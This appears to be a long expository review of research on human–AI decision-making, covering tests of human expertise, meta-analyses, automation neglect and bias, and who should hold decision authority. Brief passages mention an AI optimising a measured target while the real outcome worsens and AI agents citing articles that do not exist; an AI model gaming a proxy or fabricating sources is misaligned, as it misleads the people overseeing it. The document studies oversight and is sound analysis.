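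This result means that no algorithm limited to those nine facts could capture everything the doctors knew. It does not show how much their knowledge is worth, whether doctors who see the score will combine it well with their own information, or whether they should make the final decision. An AI that also had data on blood thinners might remove the doctors' advantage. A negative result would not be enough to justify automation, because the test may fail to detect expertise in a small sample and there can be other reasons to want a human decision-maker.

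The test requires data on the AI's inputs (or its predictions), the experts' decisions and the outcomes, so selective labels can undermine it. The hospitals largely avoided this problem because they could see whether discharged patients came back, and because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. The test also does not account for cases where the expert's decision changes the outcome, such as when admission prevents a death.

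Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure how much the extra information is worth. Let R(V) be the expected payoff of someone who uses information V perfectly. If D stands for one party's decisions, the additional value of V is

R(D and V) − R(D).

In the bail example, with costs of 3 and 1, adding the AI's verdicts to Judge B's is worth 155, because it lowers the total cost from 500 to 345, while adding Judge B's verdicts to the AI's is worth 55.

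To estimate what the human adds, an organisation can train one model to predict outcomes from the AI's predictions alone and another to predict them from both the AI's predictions and the human's decisions. It then chooses the best action under each model and compares the average payoffs. This requires past cases with known outcomes, decisions that people made before seeing the AI's prediction, and a value for each outcome. The difference in average payoffs is an upper limit on what the human adds, since it assumes perfect use of the information.

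Guo and colleagues tested the measure by asking 421 people to estimate house prices with help from one of two AIs. The AIs were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but the first used two facts that the researchers had made hard for people to interpret. By their measure, the first AI could reduce errors by 4.6 percentage points beyond what people's own estimates allowed, and the second by 2.0. The actual reductions were 6.2 and 6.0 points. When the display also highlighted where the AI had information that people lacked, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. Choosing the AI with more to add made a clear difference only when people could see what it added.

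An organisation can create the missing labels when experts can recognise a correct answer. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, have experts grade a sample of the AI's answers before deployment, then use the grades to decide which answers can go out without review. If the organisation tolerates an error rate of 5% and experts grade 100 answers, they would find one mistake or none only 3.7% of the time if the true rate were 5%. Testing many rules requires stronger evidence for each. On questions about financial reports, more grading raised the share of tasks the AI could handle alone from 2.5% to 24.2%, with an error rate of about 1.2%. This method would not work for bail, because no expert can know what a detained defendant would have done if released.

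### Experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis limited to generative AI, in which AI agents find the papers, extract the data and update the results. The effects below are differences in average performance divided by the standard deviation.

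| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effects from 74 papers | 1,955 effects from 420 papers |
| Combination compared with humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both periods, AI helped people do better than they would have alone, but on average the organisation would have done better still by using only the stronger of the two. For 2026, the comparison with the stronger of the two rests on only 171 effects, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Excluding outliers reduces the loss to 0.20.

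In the 2024 results, combinations lost 0.27 when people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether the human or the AI was better alone mattered more. Combinations gained 0.46 when the human was better and lost 0.54 when the AI was. In one set of experiments, people classified bird images with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI was again 73% accurate, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

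The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI divided the work, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not have been the cause. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models.

An average loss could mean that the people had nothing to add, or that they had the information and used it badly. Guo and colleagues separated these explanations using data from an experiment in which people tried to identify deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. The decisions people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained about 30%, less than half of what they could have achieved by using those predictions well and ignoring everything else.

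## Whether people give AI predictions the right weight

To use AI predictions better than the people in the deepfake experiment did, an organisation needs to know which mistakes its staff make. They may give the AI too little weight or too much, overrate their own information, or count the same evidence twice. Correcting one of these mistakes can make another more harmful.

### The Grether rule

Economists describe such mistakes with a rule that David Grether introduced in 1980 to study how people depart from correct probabilistic reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues apply it to AI predictions. Suppose a radiologist examines an X-ray and puts the probability of disease at q. The AI then gives a result that is L times as common among patients with the disease as among patients without it. The radiologist's final probability, p, satisfies

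log[p/(1 − p)] = b · log L + d · log[q/(1 − q)].

The odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The weight on the AI's result is b, and the weight on the radiologist's own information is d. Someone who reasons correctly gives both a weight of 1, which means multiplying their own odds by L. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when b is below d, and automation bias when b is above d.

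Suppose half of all patients have the disease, but after seeing this X-ray the radiologist puts the probability at 20%. The table shows the final probability if the AI's result has an L of 16, and if it has an L of 1, which is uninformative.

| Radiologist | b | d | Final probability (L = 16) | Final probability (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons correctly | 1 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Neglects the AI | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
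| Relies on the AI too much | 1.5 | 1 | 94% | 20% |
| Is overconfident | 1 | 2 | 50% | 6% |

When L is 16, the neglectful and overconfident radiologists give the same answer, and b is below d for both. Only the uninformative result shows that the overconfident radiologist exaggerates their own evidence. Both patterns occur in practice. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), the economist Alex Moehring reports that radiologists neglected the AI, while lay fact-checkers mainly overrated their own information. A person who overrides the AI to serve their own aims could also look neglectful.

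### When AI assistance does harm

Automation neglect wastes information, but it cannot by itself make decisions worse. If d is 1 and b is between 0 and 1, the final probability lies between the person's original estimate and the correct one, so any change in the person's decision is to the correct decision. In the example, the neglectful radiologist moves from 20% to 50%. If treatment is worthwhile above 40%, the radiologist now correctly treats the patient. If it is worthwhile only above 60%, the radiologist misses the benefit of the AI but does no worse than before. Automation bias can do harm because the estimate can overshoot the correct probability. If treatment is worthwhile only above 90%, the radiologist who relies on the AI too much treats a patient whose true probability is 80%.

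This argument assumes that L measures what the AI adds to what the person already knows. People who commit correlation neglect use the wrong L because they treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. X-rays show a shadow in 80 of these 100 patients and in 180 of the 900 healthy ones. A radiologist who sees a shadow correctly puts the probability of disease at 80/260, or 31%. If treatment is worthwhile only when that probability is above 50%, the radiologist treats nobody and makes 100 errors, all of them missed cases.

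Suppose the radiologist also has an AI that flags exactly the patients with a shadow. Its flag is four times as common among the sick as among the healthy, but the radiologist learns nothing new from it, so the correct L is 1. A radiologist who treats the flag as independent evidence uses an L of 4 and raises the estimate from 31% to 64%. The radiologist then treats all 260 flagged patients, 180 of them needlessly, and still misses 20 who are sick, so AI assistance doubles the errors to 200.

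If the same radiologist also gave the AI half weight, the estimate would rise only to 47%, and nobody would receive needless treatment. Automation neglect can therefore offset double counting. Training that corrected only the neglect would raise the number of errors from 100 to 200.

Correlation neglect can also move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a better AI can distinguish dense shadows from faint ones, and 32 of the 200 patients with faint shadows have the disease, so the AI predicts 16% for these patients. A radiologist who has seen a shadow should lower the estimate from 31% to 16%. But 16% is above the 10% average for all patients, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence raises the estimate to 43%. A smaller b would reduce this mistake without changing its direction.

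### The radiology experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested for these mistakes by asking 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The experiment had four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. Most of the radiologists assessed different patients under each condition. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four, at least two weeks apart, and 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI's predictions and then with them.

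Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. These specialists had the clinical history, which may favour radiologists who also saw it, but the main results held under several other definitions of the correct answer.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, but did not make those estimates more accurate on average. The radiologists also took 4% longer when they saw the predictions. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4.0%. The radiologists had studied 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand, and only 16% of them thought it was inaccurate. Paying the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

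The average obscures that AI assistance helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Automation neglect alone could not produce that harm. The model that best fits the data combines automation neglect with correlation neglect and has a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88. At that value of b, an AI result that should multiply the odds by 16 only doubles them.

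The researchers also sorted the radiologists' assessments by what would happen if someone treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence and gave it full weight. The error, meaning the gap between the radiologist's stated probability and the specialists' yes-or-no answer, averaged 0.22.

| Effect of treating the prediction as independent | Share of assessments | Actual change in error with AI |
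|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

These changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares. Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of missing a disease might lead radiologists to report whichever probability was higher, their own or the AI's. That would not explain why radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI gave a condition a very low probability.

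The researchers then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and a cost of about $10 for a radiologist's time. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists used the prediction correctly, it would be best to show it to them in every case they handle.

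The AI in the experiment, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and used only the image. Newer systems can be more accurate and can also use the clinical history, so a hospital that uses one should not rely on this division of cases.

People's responses to AI may also change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a health system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have developed automation bias. Rejection rates cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they do not show whether the AI or the radiologist was right.

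### How much the human and the AI overlap

Amin and colleagues model how correlation neglect affects the choice between a human, an AI and a human with AI assistance. Suppose a manager and an AI each forecast the sales of a new product from a collection of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the manager already has. The precision of a forecast is one divided by the variance of its error. The manager's own evidence has precision τ_H, the AI's has precision τ_A, and what everyone knows beforehand has precision τ₀. The manager knows how precise each source is, but treats the AI's forecast as independent. The average squared errors are

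Human alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

AI assistance: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

If the two sources did not overlap, the error with AI assistance would be 1/T. The other term is the error that overlap adds. When τ₀ and τ_H both equal 1 and the overlap is 60%, the errors are as follows.

| Precision of the AI (τ_A) | Human alone | AI assistance | AI alone | AI assistance, used perfectly |
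|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.833 | 0.492 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.556 | 0.459 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.400 | 0.397 |

The company should withhold the weakest AI's forecast from the manager, show the manager the middle AI's forecast, and let the strongest AI decide. If the manager allowed for the overlap, the company should show the forecast in all three cases.

More generally, if λ is below one half, the AI brings more new evidence than old, and assistance always improves on the human alone. If λ is above one half, assistance does harm until τ_A exceeds

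(τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1),

which is 0.4 in this example. If λ also exceeds 1/2 + τ_H/[2(τ₀ + τ_H)], or 75% here, AI assistance is never the best arrangement. The human should then decide without the AI's forecast until the AI becomes more precise than the human, at which point the AI should decide alone.

Amin and colleagues argue that better AI need not reduce the overlap. If each new version draws more clues at random from the same pool, it picks up familiar and unfamiliar ones in the same proportion. They conclude that automation eventually becomes the best choice. That conclusion depends on people never learning to allow for the overlap and on the pool being large enough. An AI that cannot access most of the useful clues may never become precise enough to replace the human.

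The model assumes that the manager has only one bias. If the manager also gave the AI's forecast a fraction b of its proper weight, a very weak AI would do harm only when λ exceeded 1 − b/2. With b = 0.26, as in the radiology experiment, this threshold would be 87% instead of 50%. Withholding a weak AI's prediction therefore makes most sense when people trust it fully and do not notice how much of it they already knew.

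### Other people and other tasks

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 online participants to judge whether the people in 160 photographs were over 21. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of participants working alone, and access to it raised average accuracy from 65.5% to 72.4%. But 68% of those who had the AI's help would have done better by simply following it.

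The researchers compared each person's average confidence with how often they were right, and called people with a small gap between the two well calibrated. Nearly 80% of people were overconfident when working alone. AI assistance helped less accurate people more and, among people of equal ability, helped the well calibrated more. People with low ability who knew it gained almost 10 percentage points. Overconfident people lost more when the AI was right, and less confident people lost more when it was wrong.

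Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a similar but much weaker pattern among the 227 radiologists. Those with lower accuracy gained more from AI, as did those with better calibration at a given level of accuracy. Radiologists whose calibration was better by a typical amount (one standard deviation) tended to gain only half a percentage point more. The relationship between calibration and gain was not statistically significant under some other measures of calibration, so this evidence alone is too weak for a hospital to use in choosing which radiologists receive AI assistance.

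People also give an algorithm's predictions the wrong weight when the value of their own information varies from case to case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. Participants tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they knew something it did not. This raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

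Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 each for sunscreen and soap. A shop manager knows that a local festival will raise sunscreen sales and correctly predicts 200. The manager has no special information about soap but predicts 140, and sales are 100. Weighting the manager's and the algorithm's forecasts equally gives 150 for sunscreen and 120 for soap. The manager should have trusted the algorithm less for sunscreen and more for soap, so no single change to the weights would correct both forecasts.

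### What an organisation can do about it

The most obvious remedy is training, which improved calibration in studies cited by Caplin and colleagues, sometimes in less than an hour. They did not train anyone in their own experiment, but they estimate from a simulation that AI would have reduced the gap between stronger and weaker performers by 61% instead of 34% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) are more pessimistic in *Calibrated Coarsening*, where they read the wider research as showing that training people out of biases mostly fails unless it is extensive, and that any benefits rarely carry over to other tasks. Knowing how often they are right also does not tell people how much of their evidence the AI already has.

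Training must depend on whether people give AI predictions too much or too little weight. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. Similar encouragement could lead to worse decisions by radiologists who already give the AI too little weight.

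An organisation can instead tell people what information the AI uses. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed participants which facts the algorithm used, and prediction error fell by 25%. In a third, they encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked, and error fell by 34%. The shop manager would then change the sunscreen forecast and leave the soap forecast alone. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for what they know, rather than asking for their own forecast. In the paper's models, this makes predictions more accurate when human forecasts contain random error. The method suits organisations that let the AI make the final decision with human advice, provided people report honestly.

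Dreyfuss and Hoong propose showing people less of the AI's prediction. Suppose half of all loan applicants repay, and a bank should approve anyone with a repayment probability above 50%. The AI gives an applicant a score of 65%, which already takes into account everything the loan officer knows, so the officer should approve the loan. But the officer's own estimate is 40%, and the officer updates it by adding only half of the AI's log-odds. The final estimate is 48%, so the officer rejects the applicant. Now suppose the officer sees only that the score is above 50%, and that applicants in this group repay 80% of the time. With the same half weight, the officer's estimate becomes 57%, and the officer approves the loan.

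They tested this with 150 loan specialists. Some saw only whether the score was above 50%, the point at which someone relying only on the AI would switch from rejecting to approving. These specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full score, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the full score. Cut-offs of 30% and 70% worked less well.

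The specialists in this experiment had no useful information beyond the AI's, so a bank free to automate would have done better by letting the AI decide. Coarser predictions are most useful when a person must make the final choice for legal or other reasons. But if that person has contextual information, hiding the difference between scores of 51% and 99% could lead to worse decisions. The method also did not help the lay fact-checkers in the study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, so an organisation should test it on its own staff first.

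Another approach is to train the AI to predict what people miss, as Amin and colleagues and Moehring both suggest. If the AI's evidence is independent of the person's, treating it as independent is no longer a mistake. In the sales example, an AI with a precision of 0.8 and no overlap would reduce the manager's error to 0.357. That is lower than the error from any option with the AI that has a precision of 1.5 and 60% overlap, even if the manager used that AI perfectly. But the less precise AI would have an error of 0.556 if it made the forecasts alone, compared with the manager's 0.500. A company that chose its AI by stand-alone accuracy would therefore pick the one that helps the manager less.

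To build such an AI, an organisation would need records of what people concluded before they saw any prediction. It might also need different versions of the AI for staff who know different things. People would still have to give the new evidence enough weight, and pointing it out does not always help. In Guo and colleagues' house-price experiment, pointing out the new evidence increased the benefit of one AI but reduced the benefit of the other.

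## How a reliable AI reduces human effort, and who should then decide

The remedies for misweighted predictions assume that people have their own evidence to combine with the AI's. Gathering that evidence, for example by interviewing an applicant or phoning a cardholder, takes effort, and a person who expects the AI to find the answer has less reason to do it. Athey and colleagues model this crowding-out of effort, which they compare to falling asleep at the wheel, and work out who should hold decision authority when the principal takes it into account.

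### The model

A company must fill a job, and the payoffs are the same as in Aghion and Tirole's model. The company's favourite candidate is worth B to the company and βb to the manager. The manager's favourite is worth αB to the company and b to the manager, and hiring nobody gives each side zero. An AI replaces the owner's investigation. Its reliability, E, is the probability that it learns the value of every option, at no extra cost, and can identify the company's favourite.

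The manager learns the payoffs with probability e, at a personal cost of g(e). The cost curve starts flat and becomes infinitely steep as e approaches 1, so the manager always does some work but never enough to be certain of learning the payoffs. As before, the company first gives one side authority, and the manager then chooses how much effort to make. The side without authority then chooses what to report to the other. The manager knows E but not whether the AI will succeed in this case, and each side can verify the other's report.

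If the manager has authority, the AI's proposal counts only when the manager has learned nothing. The expected payoffs are

Company: eαB + (1 − e)EB

Manager: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e).

If the AI has authority, the manager's proposal counts only when the AI has failed:

Company: EB + (1 − E)eαB

Manager: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e).

In the original model, an owner who delegated also investigated less. The AI's reliability doesn't depend on who decides, so delegating to the manager no longer weakens the company's own source of information.

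### Why authority makes the manager work harder

The manager adds effort until a little more of it would cost as much as it brings in. Differentiating the manager's two payoffs with respect to e gives the effort under human authority, e_H, and under AI authority, e_A:

(1 − Eβ)b = g′(e_H)

(1 − E)b = g′(e_A).

The left side of each condition is the benefit of effort. As in the original model, this benefit is larger by E(1 − β)b when the manager has authority, because the manager then gets their own way when both sides are informed. Effort is therefore higher when the human decides, unless β is 1.

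A manager's effort falls as the AI improves, but more slowly if the manager has authority. If b is 1 and β is 0.3, raising E by 10 percentage points lowers the benefit of effort by 0.03 for a manager with authority and by 0.10 for one without.

Monitoring a subordinate has a different effect. Aghion and Tirole point out that in models of monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, closer checking makes the subordinate behave better. An AI that checks expense claims should therefore make employees more careful, whereas one that searches for the best candidate does part of the manager's own work and so makes the manager's effort less worthwhile.

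Authority can also fail to motivate. In a variant that Aghion and Tirole discuss, the subordinate already knows of an option that they like but that would harm the principal. Suppose hiring a friend would bring the manager 0.5 without any research. A manager with authority can take that 0.5 anyway, so research that might bring 1 is worth only 0.5 more. If the AI decides and E is 0.4, research is worth 0.6, so the manager would work less with authority than without it. The company can restore the usual result by forbidding the harmful option, for example with a rule against hiring friends.

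The evidence that people reduce effort in response to AI is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found in their fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The radiologists who assessed chest X-rays took 4% longer with the AI's help, though they may have spent some of that time comparing the AI's view with their own. Neither result shows whether holding authority raises effort. More direct evidence comes from the laboratory version of Aghion and Tirole's model, in which people in control worked more than the theory predicted and many subordinates worked less. If people respond to an AI in the same way, taking authority from them reduces their effort by more than the model implies.

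In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, much as the model assumes. But some noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One began checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. If people do not consciously choose how much effort to put into oversight, a company cannot count on them to put in the right amount.

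### The authority rule

Athey told Miller (2020) that an organisation might want to leave people in charge even when the AI can make a better decision, because authority motivates them to pay attention. The model gives an exact condition for when this is worthwhile. The company's payoffs can be rewritten as

Human authority: EB + (α − E)B·e_H

AI authority: EB + (1 − E)αB·e_A.

Both begin with EB, which the company would get if the manager did nothing. The AI should therefore decide if

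(1 − E)α·e_A ≥ (α − E)·e_H.

The left side is what the manager's effort adds when it is only a backup. On the right side, the manager has authority, and each of the manager's successes brings the company α but displaces the AI's proposal, which would have been worth E on average.

If E is at least α, the right side is zero or negative, so the AI should always decide. In that case, no amount of research by the manager benefits the company under human authority. This result holds for any cost of effort. Aghion and Tirole had made the same point about a well-informed principal in a footnote.

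When E is below α, the answer depends on how much effort the company would lose. In an example with α = 0.8, β = 0.3, B = b = 1 and g(e) = e²/2, the marginal cost of effort is e. The manager's effort is then 1 − 0.3E with authority and 1 − E without it. If E is 0.4, that is 88% with authority and 60% without. The table shows the average outcomes for 1,000 vacancies.

| Outcome | Human authority | AI authority |
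|---|---|---|
| Manager's favourite gets the job | 880 | 360 |
| Company's favourite gets the job | 48 | 400 |
| Nobody gets the job | 72 | 240 |
| Company's average payoff | 0.752 | 0.688 |

When the AI has authority, the company gets its favourite candidate far more often, but more than three times as many jobs go unfilled. If the manager worked as hard as under human authority, giving the AI authority would raise the company's payoff by 0.070. But the manager's effort falls from 88% to 60%, which lowers the payoff by 0.134, so the company does better by 0.064 under human authority.

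As the AI improves, its failures become rarer and the manager's effort matters less.

| AI reliability (E) | Effort with human authority | Effort with AI authority | Company's payoff, human authority | Company's payoff, AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 94% | 80% | 0.764 | 0.712 |
| 0.40 | 88% | 60% | 0.752 | 0.688 |
| 0.60 | 82% | 40% | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| 0.72 | 78% | 28% | 0.783 | 0.783 |
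| 0.80 | 76% | 20% | 0.800 | 0.832 |

Substituting the two effort levels into the rule gives 0.8(1 − E)² ≥ (0.8 − E)(1 − 0.3E), which simplifies to E(0.5E − 0.36) ≥ 0. The company should therefore switch to AI authority when E reaches 0.72, which is below the 0.8 at which the AI should decide regardless of effort. With no AI, the company would get 0.8, more than it gets under either arrangement at E = 0.4, so a principal may sometimes prefer a weaker AI.

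### Two corrections to the working paper

The January 2020 working paper contains two algebraic errors that would mislead someone applying the rule. Neither affects the effort conditions, the rule, or the result that the AI should decide whenever E is at least α.

The first concerns the cost function g(e) = e^(1+γ)/(1 + γ), where γ is positive. Its marginal cost is e^γ, so the effort conditions give

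e_H/e_A = [(1 − Eβ)/(1 − E)]^(1/γ).

The working paper prints the fraction upside down and uses γ as the exponent instead of 1/γ. The printed ratio can never exceed 1, but it should be at least 1 because Athey and colleagues show that the human works at least as hard with authority as without. In the worked example with E = 0.4, the AI should decide only if the true ratio is at most 1.2. When γ is 1, the correct formula gives 1.47, which favours the human, but the printed one gives 0.68, which favours the AI.

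Athey and colleagues conclude from the printed formula that the AI should decide as long as γ is not too high. The correct ratio implies instead that the AI should decide when γ is high enough. A high γ means that effort hardly responds to incentives, so the company loses little by taking authority away from the manager.

| γ | Effort with human authority | Effort with AI authority | Company's payoff, human authority | Company's payoff, AI authority |
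|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77% | 36% | 0.710 | 0.573 |
| 1 | 88% | 60% | 0.752 | 0.688 |
| 3 | 96% | 84% | 0.783 | 0.805 |

In this example the AI should decide once γ exceeds about 2.1. The broader conclusion still holds that the case for human authority is stronger when effort responds more strongly to incentives. In the abstract published with the journal article in May 2020, Athey and colleagues write that a principal who wants human effort is more likely to let the human decide, which depends on neither slip.

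The second slip comes in a special case with γ = 1 and b = 1, where the working paper gives the benefit of AI authority over human authority as (1 − α)(1 − 2E)B. That expression is correct only if β is 1, and even then it is the rate at which the benefit changes as E rises. The benefit itself is

E(1 − E)(1 − α)B.

With α = 0.8, B = 1 and E = 0.6, AI authority is better by 0.048. Reading the printed expression as the benefit of AI authority would give −0.04 and imply that the human should decide.

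Athey and colleagues infer from it that the weaker the AI is, the more likely the principal is to choose human authority. The case of β = 1 cannot support this, because the corrected benefit is never negative. A manager who is just as happy with the company's favourite works equally hard either way, so the company gains control and loses no effort. But the inference is right for the same cost function when β is lower. Human authority is then better for a weak AI whenever α is above 1/(2 − β), and the AI should take over when E reaches

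[α(2 − β) − 1]/(α − β).

In the worked example, α has to exceed 0.59 and the switch comes at 0.72, as before.

The pattern does not hold for every cost function. Suppose the manager can either do no interviews or do a full set, which costs 0.4 and tells the manager everything. A manager with authority always does the interviews, since they are worth at least 0.7, but a manager without authority does them only if 1 − E is above 0.4.

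| AI reliability (E) | Company's payoff, human authority | Company's payoff, AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The AI should decide when E is below 0.6, because the manager will do the interviews anyway. Between 0.6 and 0.8 the manager should decide, and above 0.8 the AI should decide again. A smooth cost curve gives the same pattern if the marginal cost of effort stays close to 0.4 over most of the curve. In one version of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), workers also make full effort until the AI's reliability passes a threshold, then cut back sharply. A company therefore needs to know how reliable its AI is and whether its staff would ease off gradually or stop altogether.

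### The assumptions behind the result

In this model, the AI's goals match the company's exactly, so when it succeeds, it chooses the option worth B. If its choice were worth only 0.9B, the reliability above which it should always decide would rise from 0.8 to 0.89 in the worked example. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), which builds on the model, warns that if an AI's abilities grow faster than human oversight, it can keep improving a measured target while the outcome that target is meant to track gets worse. A hiring AI with excellent scores on the company's chosen measure might then have a much lower E than the company believes.

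Both sides can also verify what the other reports. A manager can tell without effort that the AI has really found a good candidate, and the AI never proposes a bad one by mistake. Language models that state falsehoods confidently do not fit this assumption, because someone has to spend time checking their answers. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025) study this checking in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, taking AI authority as given. In their model, firms buy answers from AI developers and resell them. A firm can reduce the risk of a false answer by checking, but its customers cannot see whether it has done so. Customers leave after a false answer, and the firm checks only to avoid losing their future payments, so a firm that places no value on future business checks nothing. Firms check more, and charge more, when more of their customers would suffer badly from an error. The threat of losing business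 can therefore lead firms to put in effort even when no human has been given the final decision.

The order of events also matters. The manager must choose how hard to work before finding out whether the AI has succeeded. If the AI reported first and reliably flagged its failures, a manager without authority would do no research on the cases the AI had solved and would have the full incentive, b, on the rest. With E = 0.4 in the worked example, AI authority would then bring the company 0.880, compared with 0.824 for human authority. AI authority would be at least as good as human authority for any cost of effort, because the manager would work equally hard on the unsolved cases under either. Human authority has an advantage in the original model only because the manager does not know which cases need attention. That assumption is reasonable for an AI that gives a fluent answer every time,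 but not for one that flags the cases it cannot solve.

The model also assumes that the manager stays in the job under either arrangement. In the example with E = 0.4, the manager's payoff, after the cost of effort, is 0.507 with authority and 0.300 without it. Without authority, a manager with other job offers might leave or ask for higher pay. Aghion and Tirole show that when keeping staff is the main concern and effort is fixed, the principal should give up the decisions that matter a lot to the subordinate and little to the principal. The company might then let a manager choose a personal assistant even if the AI would choose slightly better.

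The last assumption is that everyone knows how reliable the AI is. In practice, the manager's effort depends on how reliable the manager thinks the AI is, while the company's results also depend on how reliable the AI really is. The payoffs below are for an AI whose true reliability is 0.4.

| Reliability the manager expects | Company's payoff, human authority | Company's payoff, AI authority |
|---|---|---|
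| 0.1 | 0.788 | 0.832 |
| 0.4 | 0.752 | 0.688 |
| 0.7 | 0.716 | 0.544 |

When the manager overestimates the AI, the company loses four times as much under AI authority as under human authority, because the manager's effort falls much further. A sceptical manager works hard even as a backup, so the company should let the AI decide. Two companies with the same AI could therefore be right to make opposite choices if only one company's staff trust it.

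## When a less reliable AI serves the principal better

In the hiring example, the company gets 0.8 without an AI and less than that with an AI whose reliability is 0.4, whoever has authority. Athey and colleagues ask when a company would prefer a less reliable AI even if a better one costs no more.

### How a better AI can lower the payoff

Suppose the AI has authority and becomes slightly more reliable. The company gets its own favourite more often, but in some of those cases it would otherwise have hired the manager's favourite, which is worth almost as much. The manager also works less, so more jobs go unfilled when the AI fails. With B = 1, the company's payoff changes with E at the rate

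1 − αe − α·g′(e)/g″(e).

The first two terms are the direct gain from a better AI, and the last is the loss from lower effort. The loss is large when g″ is small, because the marginal cost of effort then changes little with the manager's effort, so a small fall in the benefit of effort causes a large fall in effort.

Proposition 1 of the paper gives two conditions, either of which is enough for the company always to prefer a more reliable AI. The first is that α is low enough, because the manager's work is then worth little to the company. The second is that

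g′(e)/[g″(e)(1 − e)] ≤ 1,

which limits how strongly effort can respond, and limits it more tightly the more often the manager succeeds. Athey and colleagues state this condition for the manager's effort under AI authority. To cover human authority as well, it must also hold at the higher effort that the manager then chooses.

In the worked example, α is 0.8, β is 0.3 and effort costs the manager e²/2. Under AI authority, the manager's effort is 1 − E and the company's payoff is E + 0.8(1 − E)². The table compares this case with one in which effort costs the manager twice as much, e².

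| AI reliability (E) | Effort, cost e²/2 | Company's payoff, cost e²/2 | Effort, cost e² | Company's payoff, cost e² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 0.800 | 50% | 0.400 |
| 0.375 | 63% | 0.688 | 31% | 0.531 |
| 0.60 | 40% | 0.728 | 20% | 0.664 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.800 | 13% | 0.775 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 0.908 | 5% | 0.904 |

At the original cost, the payoff falls until E reaches 0.375 and returns to 0.8 only at 0.75. An AI with a reliability of 0.6 brings the company 0.728 if the AI decides and 0.764 if the manager does, so the company should leave it unused. At the doubled cost, the payoff always rises with E, whether the AI or the manager decides. A manager without an AI now finds a candidate only half the time, and each 10-point rise in reliability lowers effort by 5 points instead of 10. A weaker AI can therefore be better only if the human would do well alone and their effort responds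 strongly to the AI.

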